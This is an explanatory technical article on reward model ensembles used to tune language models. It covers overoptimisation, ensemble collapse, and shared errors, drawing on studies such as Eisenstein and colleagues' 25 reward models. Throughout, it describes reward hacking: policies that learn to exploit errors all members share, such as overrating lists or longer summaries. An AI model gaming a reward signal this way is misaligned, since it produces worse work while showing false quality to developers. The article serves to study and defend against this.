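# Preventing collapse and false confidence in ensembles of reward models

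## What reward model ensembles are and why their spread matters

A reward model is a learned function that scores an AI system's behaviour, usually a written response to a prompt, in place of a human judge. Developers of language models use its scores to tune a second model, the policy, which writes the responses. A reward model ensemble consists of several reward models, called members, that all score the same response. The average of their scores tends to be steadier than any single score, and a large spread, or difference between the scores, can be a sign that the average is unreliable. The spread doesn't provide this sign if the members have become copies of one another, or if otherwise different members make the same mistake on the same response.

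### From one comparison to a tuned policy

The process starts when a person reads two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this for InstructGPT. Roughly 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, and OpenAI split each ranking into every possible pair, so nine responses gave 36 comparisons. The reward model was itself a language model, but its final layer output a single number instead of words.

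The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons, connects that number to the human choice. If r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, then

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The difference between the two rewards is therefore the log odds that a labeller prefers the first response. Training minimises the Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), averaged over all comparisons. A model that scores the preferred response one point higher predicts the human choice with probability 0.73 and has a loss of 0.31. If it scores the preferred response one point lower, the loss is 1.31, and the gradient pushes the two scores toward the right order.

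There are two common ways to use the finished scorer. In best-of-n, the policy writes n responses and the system returns the one with the highest reward, with no further training. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that it produces high-reward responses more often, and developers usually add a KL penalty. The objective is then

average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

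where π is the policy under training, π₀ is the policy it started from, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL measures how far the first distribution over responses has moved from the second. A larger β keeps the policy closer to home. Best-of-n moves the distribution too, by at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which comes to 1.8 for 16 candidates and 8.4 for 12,500. Reinforcement learning against a reward model with a KL penalty is no relic of the InstructGPT period: *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) still treats it as the dominant way to align language models with what users want.

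### Overoptimisation and the gold reward model

A reward model learns from a finite set of comparisons, and the policy soon produces responses unlike any in that set. The reward model mistakenly gives some of them high scores. The optimiser cannot distinguish these from responses that deserve high scores, so it reinforces both. Past some point, the learned reward keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls, which is called overoptimisation.

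Measuring overoptimisation takes many quality judgements at every stage of optimisation, which is expensive with human judges. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses and trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and scored the results with the gold model. As optimisation continued, the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-n it followed R = d(a − bd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b depend on the proxy. This curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance the gain is zero.

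In their runs, Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty raised the proxy score reached at a given distance from the starting policy but did not change the gold score at that distance, so it worked much like stopping early. They warned that this result may depend heavily on training settings. A penalty on distance applies equally to all movement away from the starting policy, including movement toward responses that are really better.

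More comparison data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the exercise with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and best-of-n with up to 8,192 candidates. The best gold gain they could reach grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their largest dataset had 500 times as many comparisons as their smallest (300,000 against 600), but the square root of the logarithm is only about 40 per cent larger. A plain logarithm fitted nearly as well in several of their settings, but it also flattens quickly. If more labels alone add so little room for optimisation, knowing which scores to distrust is valuable.

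Gold models are an imperfect check on ensembles because they, like the proxies, are neural networks trained on preference data, and an error common to both will not show up. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) had this concern about their own experiments in *Helping or Herding?*, where the large evaluator had learned from the same data as the models under test, so they added a separately trained language model as a second judge.

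### What an ensemble adds

The members of a reward model ensemble usually differ only in their random seed. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models this way, using the same data and settings for each. The seed set the starting values of the final scoring layer and the order of the training examples. The models should give similar scores where the training comparisons clearly determine the reward. Elsewhere the seed has more influence, and their scores may diverge.

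Accuracy on held-out comparisons does not reveal this drift. Eisenstein and colleagues trained 25 reward models per task and size, varying the random seeds, and found that the models' accuracy on familiar data differed very little, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points. But the same models gave clearly different scores to responses that a policy had selected for high reward. In one example, one model gave an off-topic reply a positive score while others marked it down. A policy trained against that model alone would have learned to write more such replies. With the whole ensemble, a developer can average the scores or lower the reward where the models disagree.

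The spread between members should reflect epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty that more data could remove. It differs from label noise, which would remain however much data was collected. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, and more labels would not make them unanimous about two responses of nearly equal merit. *RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing uncertainty methods in reward models, explains that the Bradley-Terry model treats the reward as a fixed function. Randomness in human choice enters only when σ turns a difference in reward into a probability, so uncertainty about the reward itself is all epistemic. Some researchers also model noise in the reward, using a reward model that predicts a variance alongside each score, but that variance is separate from the spread between members.

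A pair of responses on which the ensemble predicts a 50 per cent preference shows why the distinction matters. That figure can arise in two ways:

- Every member gives the two responses equal rewards, so every member predicts 50 per cent. The members agree that the choice is a toss-up.
- Half the members put the first response three points ahead and half put it three points behind. Each member is about 95 per cent sure, and they contradict one another.

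The standard tool for separating the cases is entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an outcome is. *AERO* (2026), a paper on choosing response pairs for human labelling, subtracts the average entropy of the members' individual predictions from the entropy of their averaged prediction. The subtracted part is the ambiguity that remains even if one model is taken as correct, and the rest is disagreement between members. In both cases above, the averaged prediction has an entropy of 0.69 (in natural units). When all members predict 50 per cent, their individual entropies are also 0.69, so the disagreement is zero. When they contradict one another, their individual entropies are 0.19, so the disagreement is 0.50. More labels would help to settle the second pair but would do little for the first.

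### The free constant in every prompt

The spread can be misleading because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Adding any number C(x) to every reward for prompt x leaves the difference, the predicted preference and the loss unchanged. C(x) can vary from prompt to prompt, and the comparisons don't determine it.

Adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores for a given prompt is harmless when the model is used alone. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows in two lemmas that rewards differing only by a function of the prompt imply the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy under a KL penalty. Best-of-n selection is also unaffected, since adding the same constant to all n candidates' scores does not change which one ranks first. In an ensemble, however, each member can learn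 a different constant, so the spread includes differences between these constants as well as any real disagreement.

Take two members, A and B, that score the same pair:

| Member | Preferred response | Other response | Difference | Squared sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 9 |
| B | −3.0 | −4.0 | 1.0 | 49 |

Reward models A and B make the same prediction and have the same loss. Yet the standard deviation of their raw scores is 3.5 on each response, which looks like strong disagreement. B always gives the lower score, so a cautious rule that takes the minimum would never use A's score.

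The remedy is a centring term that training adds to the loss for each pair:

−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) + γ (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²

with γ a small positive weight. The first part is flat with respect to the constant, so even a slight pull from the second decides it. Member A does best to shift down by 1.5 and member B to shift up by 3.5. Both arrive at 0.5 and −0.5, and the spread falls to zero. Eisenstein and colleagues introduced the term for ensembles, but the formula in their paper adds it to an objective that training maximises, which would drive the sums away from zero. Anyone implementing it should use the form in *RewardUQ*, where training minimises the whole expression.

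Centring preserves real disagreement between the models. Suppose B had scored the pair −4.0 and −3.0, reversing A's preference. After centring, A gives 0.5 and −0.5 while B gives −0.5 and 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.7 on both responses. The raw scores would have given standard deviations of 4.2 for the first response and 2.8 for the second. A policy penalised for raw spread would therefore lean toward the second response only because of B's arbitrary constant.

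Centring during training does not guarantee that a member's offset will be zero on every prompt. When a prompt has several ranked responses, the reward sums of its pairs cannot all be zero unless the model flattens real differences in quality, which is a reason to keep γ small. On new prompts, centring also depends on how well the member generalises. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that even after one overall average is subtracted from each member, any offsets specific to a member and a prompt still add directly to the measured disagreement. An auditor can remove these offsets by sampling several responses to each prompt and subtracting each member's average for that prompt before computing the spread.

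### Collapse and false confidence

With the constants removed, a small spread should mean that the data determine the reward. Sometimes, though, it means only that the members have come to compute nearly the same function, which is called collapse. *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy, 2026) reports a clear case outside reward modelling, in networks that process graph data. On a road-traffic task, a five-member ensemble's uncertainty estimates were uniformly low, and its probabilistic predictions scored worse than making the same guess for every input. *Maximizing Overall Diversity for Improved Uncertainty Estimates in Deep Ensembles* (2019) uses the term "uncertainty collapse" for an ensemble that appears highly confident about inputs far from any training data.

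False confidence is a broader term than collapse and means that the ensemble's spread is small where its error is large. Collapse causes it, but so does shared error, the part of the error that is the same in every member. Eisenstein and colleagues give an example in which every member gave a positive score to a long-winded reply that never answered the question. Members trained on the same labels are prone to shared error because a mislabelled comparison pulls all of them in the same direction.

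Afrin and Shihab make the difference exact in a simple model. Write each member's error as c + uⱼ, where c is common to all J members and uⱼ belongs to member j alone, with all these parts independent. The average of the scores then has error variance Var(c) + Var(u)/J, while the expected disagreement, measured as the variance across members, is Var(u)(J − 1)/J. The shared part is missing from the second expression. With five members and round numbers:

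| Ensemble | Var(c) | Var(u) | Expected disagreement | Error variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate errors | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Collapsed | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Different members, shared error | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

The collapsed ensemble can be detected by testing it on unfamiliar responses, where its members should disagree somewhat but show no disagreement. The ensemble with different members and a shared error is harder to detect because it shows exactly as much disagreement as the ensemble with separate errors, even though its average has six times the error variance. A policy optimised for a high average score will favour responses on which the shared error c is large and positive, and in this model the spread on those responses is no greater than on any others.

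Afrin and Shihab prove that one cannot identify error shared by every member of an ensemble from the members' scores without outside evidence or further assumptions. The scores stay the same if one adds any response-dependent amount to the true quality and subtracts it from every member's error. Human labels are one source of outside evidence. *RewardUQ* uses labelled pairs to count "confident false" predictions. It draws an interval around each response's average reward, with a width proportional to the spread, and counts the pairs in which the two intervals do not overlap and the ensemble prefers the wrong response.

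## How ensemble members become alike during training

Members of a reward model ensemble can lose most of their differences before anyone trains a policy against them, and they usually have few to begin with. Each member typically starts as a copy of the same pretrained language model with a new final layer, and learns from the same comparisons with the same loss. The random seed affects only the new layer and the order of the comparisons, so members start with nearly all their weights in common.

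Developers build ensemble members from one shared pretrained network because pretraining a second is expensive. *Ex Uno Pluria* (2024), a paper on ensembles of pretrained networks, explains that providers of large models usually release only one copy for this reason.

Training then removes some of the differences that the seed created. One cause is weight decay, a penalty on the weights' squared size that developers add to limit overfitting. It pulls every weight toward zero, so it pulls every member toward the same point.

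### Linear reward heads on frozen features

We can work out exactly how members become alike in the kind of ensemble that takes the least compute. Its members share a frozen pretrained network, which turns each prompt x and response y into a vector of features φ(x, y). Each member is a linear head, a vector of weights w, and its reward is w·φ(x, y). *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes an ensemble of this kind, with ten heads on one copy of Gemma-2B-IT, a small language model from Google. Each head has 2,048 trainable parameters, for a total of 20,480.

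The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on how the features of the two responses differ. Write δᵢ = φ(xᵢ, yᵢ⁺) − φ(xᵢ, yᵢ⁻) for comparison i. With n comparisons and weight decay of strength λ, each head minimises

L(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−w·δᵢ)) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The first part is convex, so it has no separate valleys, though it can be flat in some directions. The second part curves upward in every direction, so the sum of the two has exactly one minimum. Every fully trained head ends up there, whatever its starting weights. Under gradient descent with small steps, the distance between any two heads shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λt), where t is the number of steps times the learning rate.

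Setting the gradient to zero shows where the minimum lies:

w* = (1/(λn)) Σᵢ σ(−w*·δᵢ) δᵢ.

The weight vector w* is a weighted sum of the δᵢ, the feature differences between the two responses in each training pair. If the responses in a pair never differ along some direction in feature space, every δᵢ is zero in that direction, and so is w*. All the heads then give that feature zero weight, so it adds no spread to their scores, even though the comparisons carry no information about it.

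Take two features, one for how well a response answers the question and one for how much of it is laid out as a table. In every training pair the responses differ by one unit in the first feature and not at all in the second, and labellers prefer the better answer 80 per cent of the time. With λ = 0.01, two heads end up as follows:

| Head | Starting weights | Trained with weight decay | Trained without it |
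|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.5, 1.0) | (1.31, 0) | (1.39, 1.0) |
| B | (−0.5, −1.0) | (1.31, 0) | (1.39, −1.0) |

A policy then writes two equally good answers to a new prompt, one with no table and one with three units of table. The heads trained with weight decay score both answers the same, so each predicts a 50 per cent preference. The entropy calculation from the previous section would attribute all of the uncertainty to label ambiguity and none to disagreement. A system that picks pairs for labelling by disagreement would skip this pair, even though nobody has labelled one like it.

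Without weight decay, head A scores the answer with the table three points higher than the other answer, and head B scores it three points lower. If we subtract each head's average over the two answers, the standard deviation across the heads is 2.1 for each answer. The heads still differ because each comparison's gradient is a multiple of δᵢ, which has no component in the table direction, so gradient descent never changes the weight in that direction.

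Real training runs stop before reaching the minimum, so the amount of collapse depends on how long they last. In a direction in which the data never vary, each step of plain gradient descent multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ, where η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. With λ = 0.01 and η = 0.1, the starting differences between members halve in about 700 steps. With η = 0.001, they take about 69,000. An auditor can multiply the learning rate, the weight decay and the number of steps to estimate how much of the starting difference is left. If the product is well above 1, little remains. This rule is only approximate for optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each weight separately. Heads trained on stored features are the most likely to lose their starting differences, because training them for many steps takes little compute.

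Giving each head its own random sample of the comparisons helps only partly. The minima move apart because each head fits different labels, and a feature that varies in only a few pairs may vary in some heads' samples but not in others. But each minimum is still a weighted sum of δᵢ, so if no comparison varies the table feature, resampling will not make fully trained heads disagree about tables.

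### What remains without weight decay

Leaving out weight decay preserves some spread among ensemble members but lets them overfit. *Bayesian Inference with Anchored Ensembles of Neural Networks* (Pearce, Anastassacos and colleagues, 2018) shows this with small networks fitted to a few noisy points. Networks trained without weight decay differed in the gaps between the points but overfitted the data, while those trained with it produced much the same smooth curve there. The paper's solution is to pull each member toward its own starting weights instead of toward zero. This is a form of prior anchoring, and *RewardUQ* applies it to reward heads.

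The spread that survives also has an arbitrary size. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, derived it for linear models with squared loss, no weight decay and more weights than data points. If the starting weights are independent draws with standard deviation α, the variance of the trained members' predictions at input x is

α²‖P x‖²,

where P x is the part of x that lies in directions absent from the training data. Gradient-descent ensembles of 256 members, with 60 weights and 20 data points, matched this formula with a median error of 1.9 per cent while Young varied α by a factor of about 300.

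The second factor, ‖P x‖², is useful because it grows as an input moves into unfamiliar directions. The first, α², depends only on the scale of the starting weights, which is set in the training code. If the true weights came from a distribution with standard deviation τ, the correct variance would be τ²‖P x‖², so the ensemble's variance is wrong by a factor of (α/τ)². Halving the scale of the starting weights would cut the variance to a quarter without adding any information about the true weights. The ensemble's spread can therefore rank responses by how far they stray from the training comparisons, but it doesn't measure the size of the likely error.

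Young proved that disagreement also goes to zero without weight decay whenever the training objective has a single best predictor and training reliably finds it. In the accompanying experiment, a hidden coin set the probability of a "yes" answer to either 0.9 or 0.1. The available data had no connection to the coin, so the best prediction was 50 per cent. Early in training, eight small networks disagreed by 0.231 nats (the natural unit of entropy) because they had different starting weights. After 3,000 times as much training, they disagreed by only 0.00035 nats because each had learned to answer 50 per cent. At either time, knowing the coin would have removed 0.368 nats of uncertainty. Unlike reward models, these networks learned from many simulated datasets, but the outcome resembles the table example in that the members give the same uncertain answer, and their agreement doesn't show how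 much they could still learn.

Ordinary networks trained on a single dataset can also become alike. Diaz-Bone, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Epistemic Value Functions for Optimistic Exploration*, fitted a plain ten-member ensemble to a synthetic curve with clusters of training points. The spread of the members' predictions collapsed in the gaps between the clusters, where there was no training data.

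### Tuning the whole network

Most reward models are not linear heads. When a developer tunes the whole network, the features change during training and the loss is no longer convex. The proof of a single minimum then no longer applies, and two members can reach different functions that fit the comparisons equally well.

In practice the members tend to stay close anyway. In *To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin*, Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues (2023) write that networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint end up in the same basin, a connected low-loss region of the space of possible weights, which limits their diversity. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) gives the same reason for the small gains from ensembling fine-tuned models. Sadrtdinov and colleagues also found that ensembles improved when their members explored the basin more widely, but got worse when members left it, because they lost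 the benefit of pretraining. *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020) instead gets diversity from separately pretrained networks.

The linear case helps explain why the starting point matters so much. While the weights move only a little, a network's output changes almost linearly with them, so fine-tuning behaves roughly like training a linear head with an enormous number of features. Without weight decay, linear heads that start out different stay different in the feature directions that the training data don't cover. But copies of one pretrained network start out identical below the final layer. Only their new final layers differ at first. Those differences spread to the lower layers during training, because the gradient for the lower layers passes through the final layer, but how far they spread has to be measured.

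The best measurements come from language models, not reward models. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, trained small character-level models. Some members had entirely separate runs. Others shared a run up to a branching point and then saw the remaining text in different orders. The measure of spread was the amount by which pooling the members' predictions lowered the loss below the members' average, which is zero when they agree. The share of spread lost to the common history followed

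0.857 × (b/T)^0.445,

where b/T is the fraction of training that the members shared. Sharing half of the run cost about 63 per cent of the spread, and the formula puts the loss at 82 per cent when members share nine tenths.

LoRA, which saves compute by training small added matrices and freezing the original weights, reduced the spread further. Pairs of LoRA models that branched 62.5 per cent of the way through the run had a quarter to half of the spread of fully fine-tuned pairs that branched at the same point. Combining this with the formula gives roughly 8 to 15 per cent of the spread of fully separate runs. Larger LoRA matrices gave better individual models, but even very large ones kept less than half of the spread of the fully fine-tuned pairs.

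Reward models share far more of their training than this, because the few epochs on human comparisons are a small part of the training behind a language model. The formula can't be extrapolated that far, since it predicts that members sharing the whole run would keep 14 per cent of the spread, when identical models would have none. Reward models also get new final layers and a new task, which Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did not test in their branching experiments. Sharing more training probably reduces the spread among reward models too, but perhaps not by the same percentages.

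### Gleave and Irving's test on reward models

Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether the spread left after fine-tuning is useful. They trained on about 93,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, using pretrained language models with 117 million to 1.3 billion parameters. Each member started as a copy of the pretrained model with a new random final layer, and they tuned the entire network. They also bootstrapped the data by giving each comparison a weight of 2 or 0 for each member, independently and with equal probability, so each member trained on a different random subset of about half the comparisons.

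The first test was active learning, in which the ensemble is used to choose the comparisons that humans label next. If the spread reflects epistemic uncertainty, labels for the pairs with the most spread should improve the models more than labels for random pairs. Gleave and Irving selected 4,096 comparisons for the 417-million-parameter ensemble, each from 16 random candidates, and tested three selection methods. One took the pair with the largest variance between members. Another, Thompson sampling, picked a member at random and followed its highest score. The third took the pair whose predicted preference was closest to 50 per cent, without using the ensemble. Over five training seeds, none of the three significantly beat random choice. In earlier work by Christiano and colleagues, a similar variance rule had improved learning in about three quarters of the robotics and Atari tasks.

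Active learning can fail for reasons unrelated to the variance between members, such as a poor selection rule or comparisons that are all about equally informative. So Gleave and Irving built a second test in which they knew the right answers. They trained an "oracle" reward model on all the human comparisons, sampled new labels from its predicted probabilities, and trained ensembles on a subset of the relabeled data. For every pair, they could then compare the variance between members with the ensemble's actual error, measured as the KL divergence between its prediction and the oracle's.

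The rank correlation between the ensemble's spread and its error was 0.25 with three members and peaked at 0.36 with 42. The researchers estimated that spread explained at most about 13 per cent of the variance in error. Bootstrapping raised the correlation slightly, but the confidence intervals overlapped. The ensemble's averaged predictions were well calibrated on the human data, meaning that its stated probabilities matched how often it was right. An audit that checked only calibration would therefore have passed the ensemble, even though its spread predicted its errors poorly.

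Gleave and Irving seem optimistic in suggesting, from the upward trend, that ensembles of thousands of members might be good enough. If the scores are roughly normal, the standard error of the variance estimated for one pair is about as large as the variance itself with three members, but only 22 per cent of it with 42. Most of the noise from having few members was therefore already gone when the correlation was 0.36, and adding more members of the same kind can't raise the correlation much further.

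They suspected that the shared pretrained model caused the weak result, because members must stay close to it to benefit from pretraining and so end up too similar to reveal their errors. They didn't test this with separately pretrained members, though Eisenstein and colleagues later did. They also studied only summarisation, where random selection may be unusually hard to beat. The oracle test does rule out the selection rule as the only problem. In 2026, Afrin and Shihab still described this earlier study as the closest reward-model work on using disagreement to guide labelling.

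Shared starting weights are unlikely to be the only cause, because members that start from different weights can also become alike. Vieira and colleagues studied graph networks with independent random starting weights, and the networks' predictions still became very similar. When the test data shifted away from the training data and errors grew, ensembling still improved the log loss by less than 3 per cent.

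### Larger networks

Network size may be another reason ensemble members become alike. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) reported that the disagreement between networks shrinks as they get larger, even on unfamiliar inputs, and called this epistemic uncertainty collapse.

Kirsch began with a provable case, in which each ensemble member is itself the average of M independently trained networks. As M grows, the averages all approach the same value, so the disagreement between them goes to zero however much the individual networks differ. Kirsch then tested this by grouping 24 image classifiers in various ways, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve. Larger groups disagreed less about images of a kind absent from training, and their disagreement became a somewhat less reliable way to identify those images.

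One hypothesis is that a single wide network averages internally over many units that would disagree if separated. Kirsch trained ten-member ensembles of simple networks on handwritten digits and found that members disagreed less when the networks were wider, even at similar accuracy. This held both on digits and on pictures of clothing, which the networks had never trained on. Kirsch also extracted ten sub-networks from one wide network by switching off different sets of weights, and these recovered much of the missing disagreement. Kirsch acknowledges that this result fits the hypothesis but does not prove it, and calls a proposed link to the theory of infinitely wide networks speculative.

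In the digit experiment, the wider networks disagreed less overall, but their disagreement separated clothing from digits slightly better. If a developer uses the spread as an alarm, a threshold set on a small reward model could therefore miss bad responses on a larger one, even if the larger ensemble's spread still ranks them correctly, so the threshold needs resetting whenever the model size changes.

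Ravanbakhsh and colleagues have since measured the effect of size in language models, using 72 comparisons between public models as well as their own. The spread fell as N^(−γ), where N is the number of parameters and γ lay between about 0.08 and 0.20, so a model ten times larger has 17 to 37 per cent less spread. The error that remained after pooling the members, including their shared error, fell faster. They therefore estimate that, as models get larger, spread accounts for a growing share of the error that better models could remove. How fast that share grows depends on how much of the loss one assumes no model could remove.

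This result is more encouraging than Kirsch's, but it applies most directly to members with separate pretraining runs. In three of the public model families in the study, the models differed only in their pretraining seeds, and another set paired models from different generations of Qwen, Alibaba's language models. Reward models fine-tuned from one checkpoint share a pretraining run, and nobody has shown that their spread holds up equally well in larger models.

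## How policy optimisation finds errors that all members share

Even an ensemble that hasn't collapsed can be confidently wrong. If its members disagree about many responses but all overrate one kind, a policy trained on their average score learns to write that kind.

### Shared and individual error

Suppose J members score the responses to one prompt, with constant offsets removed. Member j gives the score q + eⱼ, where q is the true quality and eⱼ is the member's error. Each error has variance σ², and ρ is the average correlation between two members' errors. In the earlier split eⱼ = c + uⱼ, the shared part c has variance ρσ² and the individual part uⱼ has variance (1 − ρ)σ².

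The error of the average score, ē, is the sum of the J errors divided by J. Its variance therefore collects J variances of σ² and J(J − 1) covariances of ρσ², all divided by J²:

Var(ē) = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

The expected disagreement follows from an identity. For any single response, the mean of the squared errors equals the square of the mean error plus the variance across members. Averaging over responses turns this into σ² = Var(ē) + E[D], where D is the variance across members. Subtracting gives

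E[D] = σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

Afrin and Shihab explain the two formulas geometrically. The J errors on one response form a vector. The average score depends only on the component of that vector along the direction in which all the errors rise by the same amount, and disagreement depends only on the component at right angles to that direction.

With five members and σ² = 1, the formulas give:

| Average correlation ρ | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement | Effective number of members |
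|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 1.2 |

The error variance and the disagreement add up to 1 in every row, so among ensembles whose members are equally accurate, the one with more disagreement has the better average. An auditor can't use this directly, because σ² is unknown. Five members with σ² = 0.2 and independent errors have an expected disagreement of 0.16, the same as in the last row, but their average has an error variance of 0.04, which is 21 times smaller than the last row's 0.84.

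The effective number of members is J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ), a formula from survey sampling. It is the number of members with independent errors whose average would be equally accurate. As J grows it approaches 1/ρ, so at a correlation of 0.8 no ensemble of any size is worth more than 1.25 independent members. (A mixed panel of four real reward models in Afrin and Shihab's audit was worth about 1.5.)

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that averaging helps by bringing the learned reward closer to the true reward, q, on the starting model's responses. But if the members share an error, c, their average approaches q + c as the ensemble grows.

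### Why the members' scores cannot reveal shared error

Suppose all five members score a plain answer at about 1 and the same answer formatted as a list at about 3. The list may really be better by 2 points, or the two answers may be equally good and every member may overrate lists by 2 points. The scores are the same in both cases, so no statistic computed from them, such as the average, the spread or the correlations between members, can distinguish the two. A sixth member that also scored the list at 3 would be equally consistent with both explanations.

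Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that scores alone cannot identify shared error. Assumptions about how the scores arise can sometimes make it identifiable. They cite CARE, which separates quality from shared influences without labels, provided that its model of those influences is right. The alternative is to use an outside judge of quality, but the judge also makes errors. Independent noise in its judgements looks like error that all the members share, so it makes the ensemble look worse than it is. The measurement also misses any mistakes that the judge shares with the members.

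### How search amplifies shared error

Error on the responses that optimisation selects matters more than average error over all responses. In best-of-n, the winner's average score can exceed its true quality by at most the largest ē among the n candidates.

Afrin and Shihab bound this maximum by assuming that the errors have light tails. Precisely, they require E[exp(λē)] ≤ exp(λ²v/2) for every λ, which normally distributed errors satisfy with v equal to their variance. Errors that satisfy the condition are called sub-Gaussian. For any positive λ,

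E[max ē] ≤ (1/λ) log Σₖ E[exp(λēₖ)] ≤ (log n)/λ + λv/2.

The first step holds because the exponential of the largest error is at most the sum of all n exponentials. The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(2 log n / v), which gives

expected overstatement ≤ √(2v log n).

For the five members with unit error variance and 32 candidates, the bound is about 2.4 when the correlation is 0.8 and about 1.2 when it is zero. An offset shared by all candidates for a prompt would add to these figures but would not change which candidate wins. Afrin and Shihab also show that the chosen candidate's true quality falls short of the best candidate's by at most twice the bound, in expectation.

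Both bounds grow with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from 32 candidates to 1,024 multiplies them by only 1.4. But adding members barely lowers the bounds when errors are highly correlated. At a correlation of 0.8, even an unlimited number of members would only lower the bound for 32 candidates from 2.41 to 2.35.

These are upper limits, and typical overstatement is smaller because a high score often does reflect high quality. If true quality also has variance 1, and quality and errors are normally distributed and independent across candidates, the winner among 32 has an expected error of about 1.3 at a correlation of 0.8 and 0.4 at a correlation of zero. The expected disagreement on that winner is 0.16 and 0.80 respectively, the same as on any other candidate. The ensemble with the higher correlation therefore overstates its choice by more than three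 times as much, but shows only a fifth of the disagreement. Afrin and Shihab simulated 120 combinations of ensemble size, correlation and number of candidates under these assumptions, and the overstatement never exceeded 56 per cent of the bound.

Reinforcement learning amplifies shared error in a similar way. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy's probability for each response is the starting probability multiplied by exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) restates this standard result. If β = 0.5 and all five members overrate a response by 2 points, its average reward rises by 2 and it becomes e⁴, or about 55, times as likely relative to the others. If only one member overrates it by 2 points, the average rises by 0.4 and the factor is about 2.2. Averaging does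 not reduce shared errors, so they add more reward, and the optimiser favours them without any special means of looking for them.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that a policy's gain in reward grows at most in proportion to √KL when the reward has sub-Gaussian tails under the starting policy. Applied to the error of the average score, the same argument limits expected overstatement to √(2v × KL). Best-of-32 moves the policy by at most 2.5 in KL, which gives limits of 2.0 and 1.0 for the two ensembles. For a policy that reinforcement learning has moved by 50, the limits are 9.2 and 4.5.

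The assumption about tails matters because a KL penalty may not stop a policy from exploiting heavy-tailed reward error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) shows that, with such error, a policy can collect a lot of false reward from rare responses while its KL divergence from the reference policy stays small. A bounded or light-tailed reward prevents this. An auditor who estimates v from ordinary responses learns little about the tails, because the responses that a strongly optimised policy favours may be too rare to appear in the sample.

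### Eisenstein and colleagues' 25 reward models

The founding experiment on shared error in reward models is the one by Eisenstein and colleagues. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five copies differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of pretraining text. Fine-tuning each copy five times per task gave the 25 reward models per task and size, from which they built ensembles of five. (Ensembles whose members had separate pretraining did best.)

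Eisenstein and colleagues used reinforcement learning to tune policies on three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, replying to users as an assistant, and summarising news articles. They also tested best-of-n on the first two. The reward models for those two tasks learned from human comparisons, while the reward models for the news task scored whether the article supported the summary.

One evaluator was a larger T5 reward model trained on the same data as the ensembles. The other was PaLM 2, also a Google model, which compared responses from the tuned and untuned policies. PaLM 2 detected more overoptimisation from reinforcement learning than the T5 evaluator did, as one would expect if the T5 evaluator shared some of the members' errors.

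Their best-of-n figures suggest how much of a score gain is individual error. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 Reddit summaries, its own average score rose from 0.67 to 2.88. Reward models with different pretraining scored the same picks at 2.35 on average, so about 76 per cent of the gain also appeared in their scores. The share was almost the same with two candidates as with 64. The remaining quarter was specific to the model that picked the summaries, and an ensemble can average much of it away. The other three quarters could be real quality, shared error or a mixture, and the scores don't show which.

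The policies' outputs showed that some of it was shared error. Eisenstein and colleagues trained policies against individual members and against the whole ensemble, and found the same habits in both:

| Task | What changed in the policy's output |
|---|---|
| Assistant replies | Lists made up roughly 50 per cent of replies, against about 8 per cent of responses in the human comparisons |
| Reddit summaries | Summaries became about twice as long, and the longest passage copied from the post also doubled |
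| News summaries | Summaries became shorter and left out numbers |

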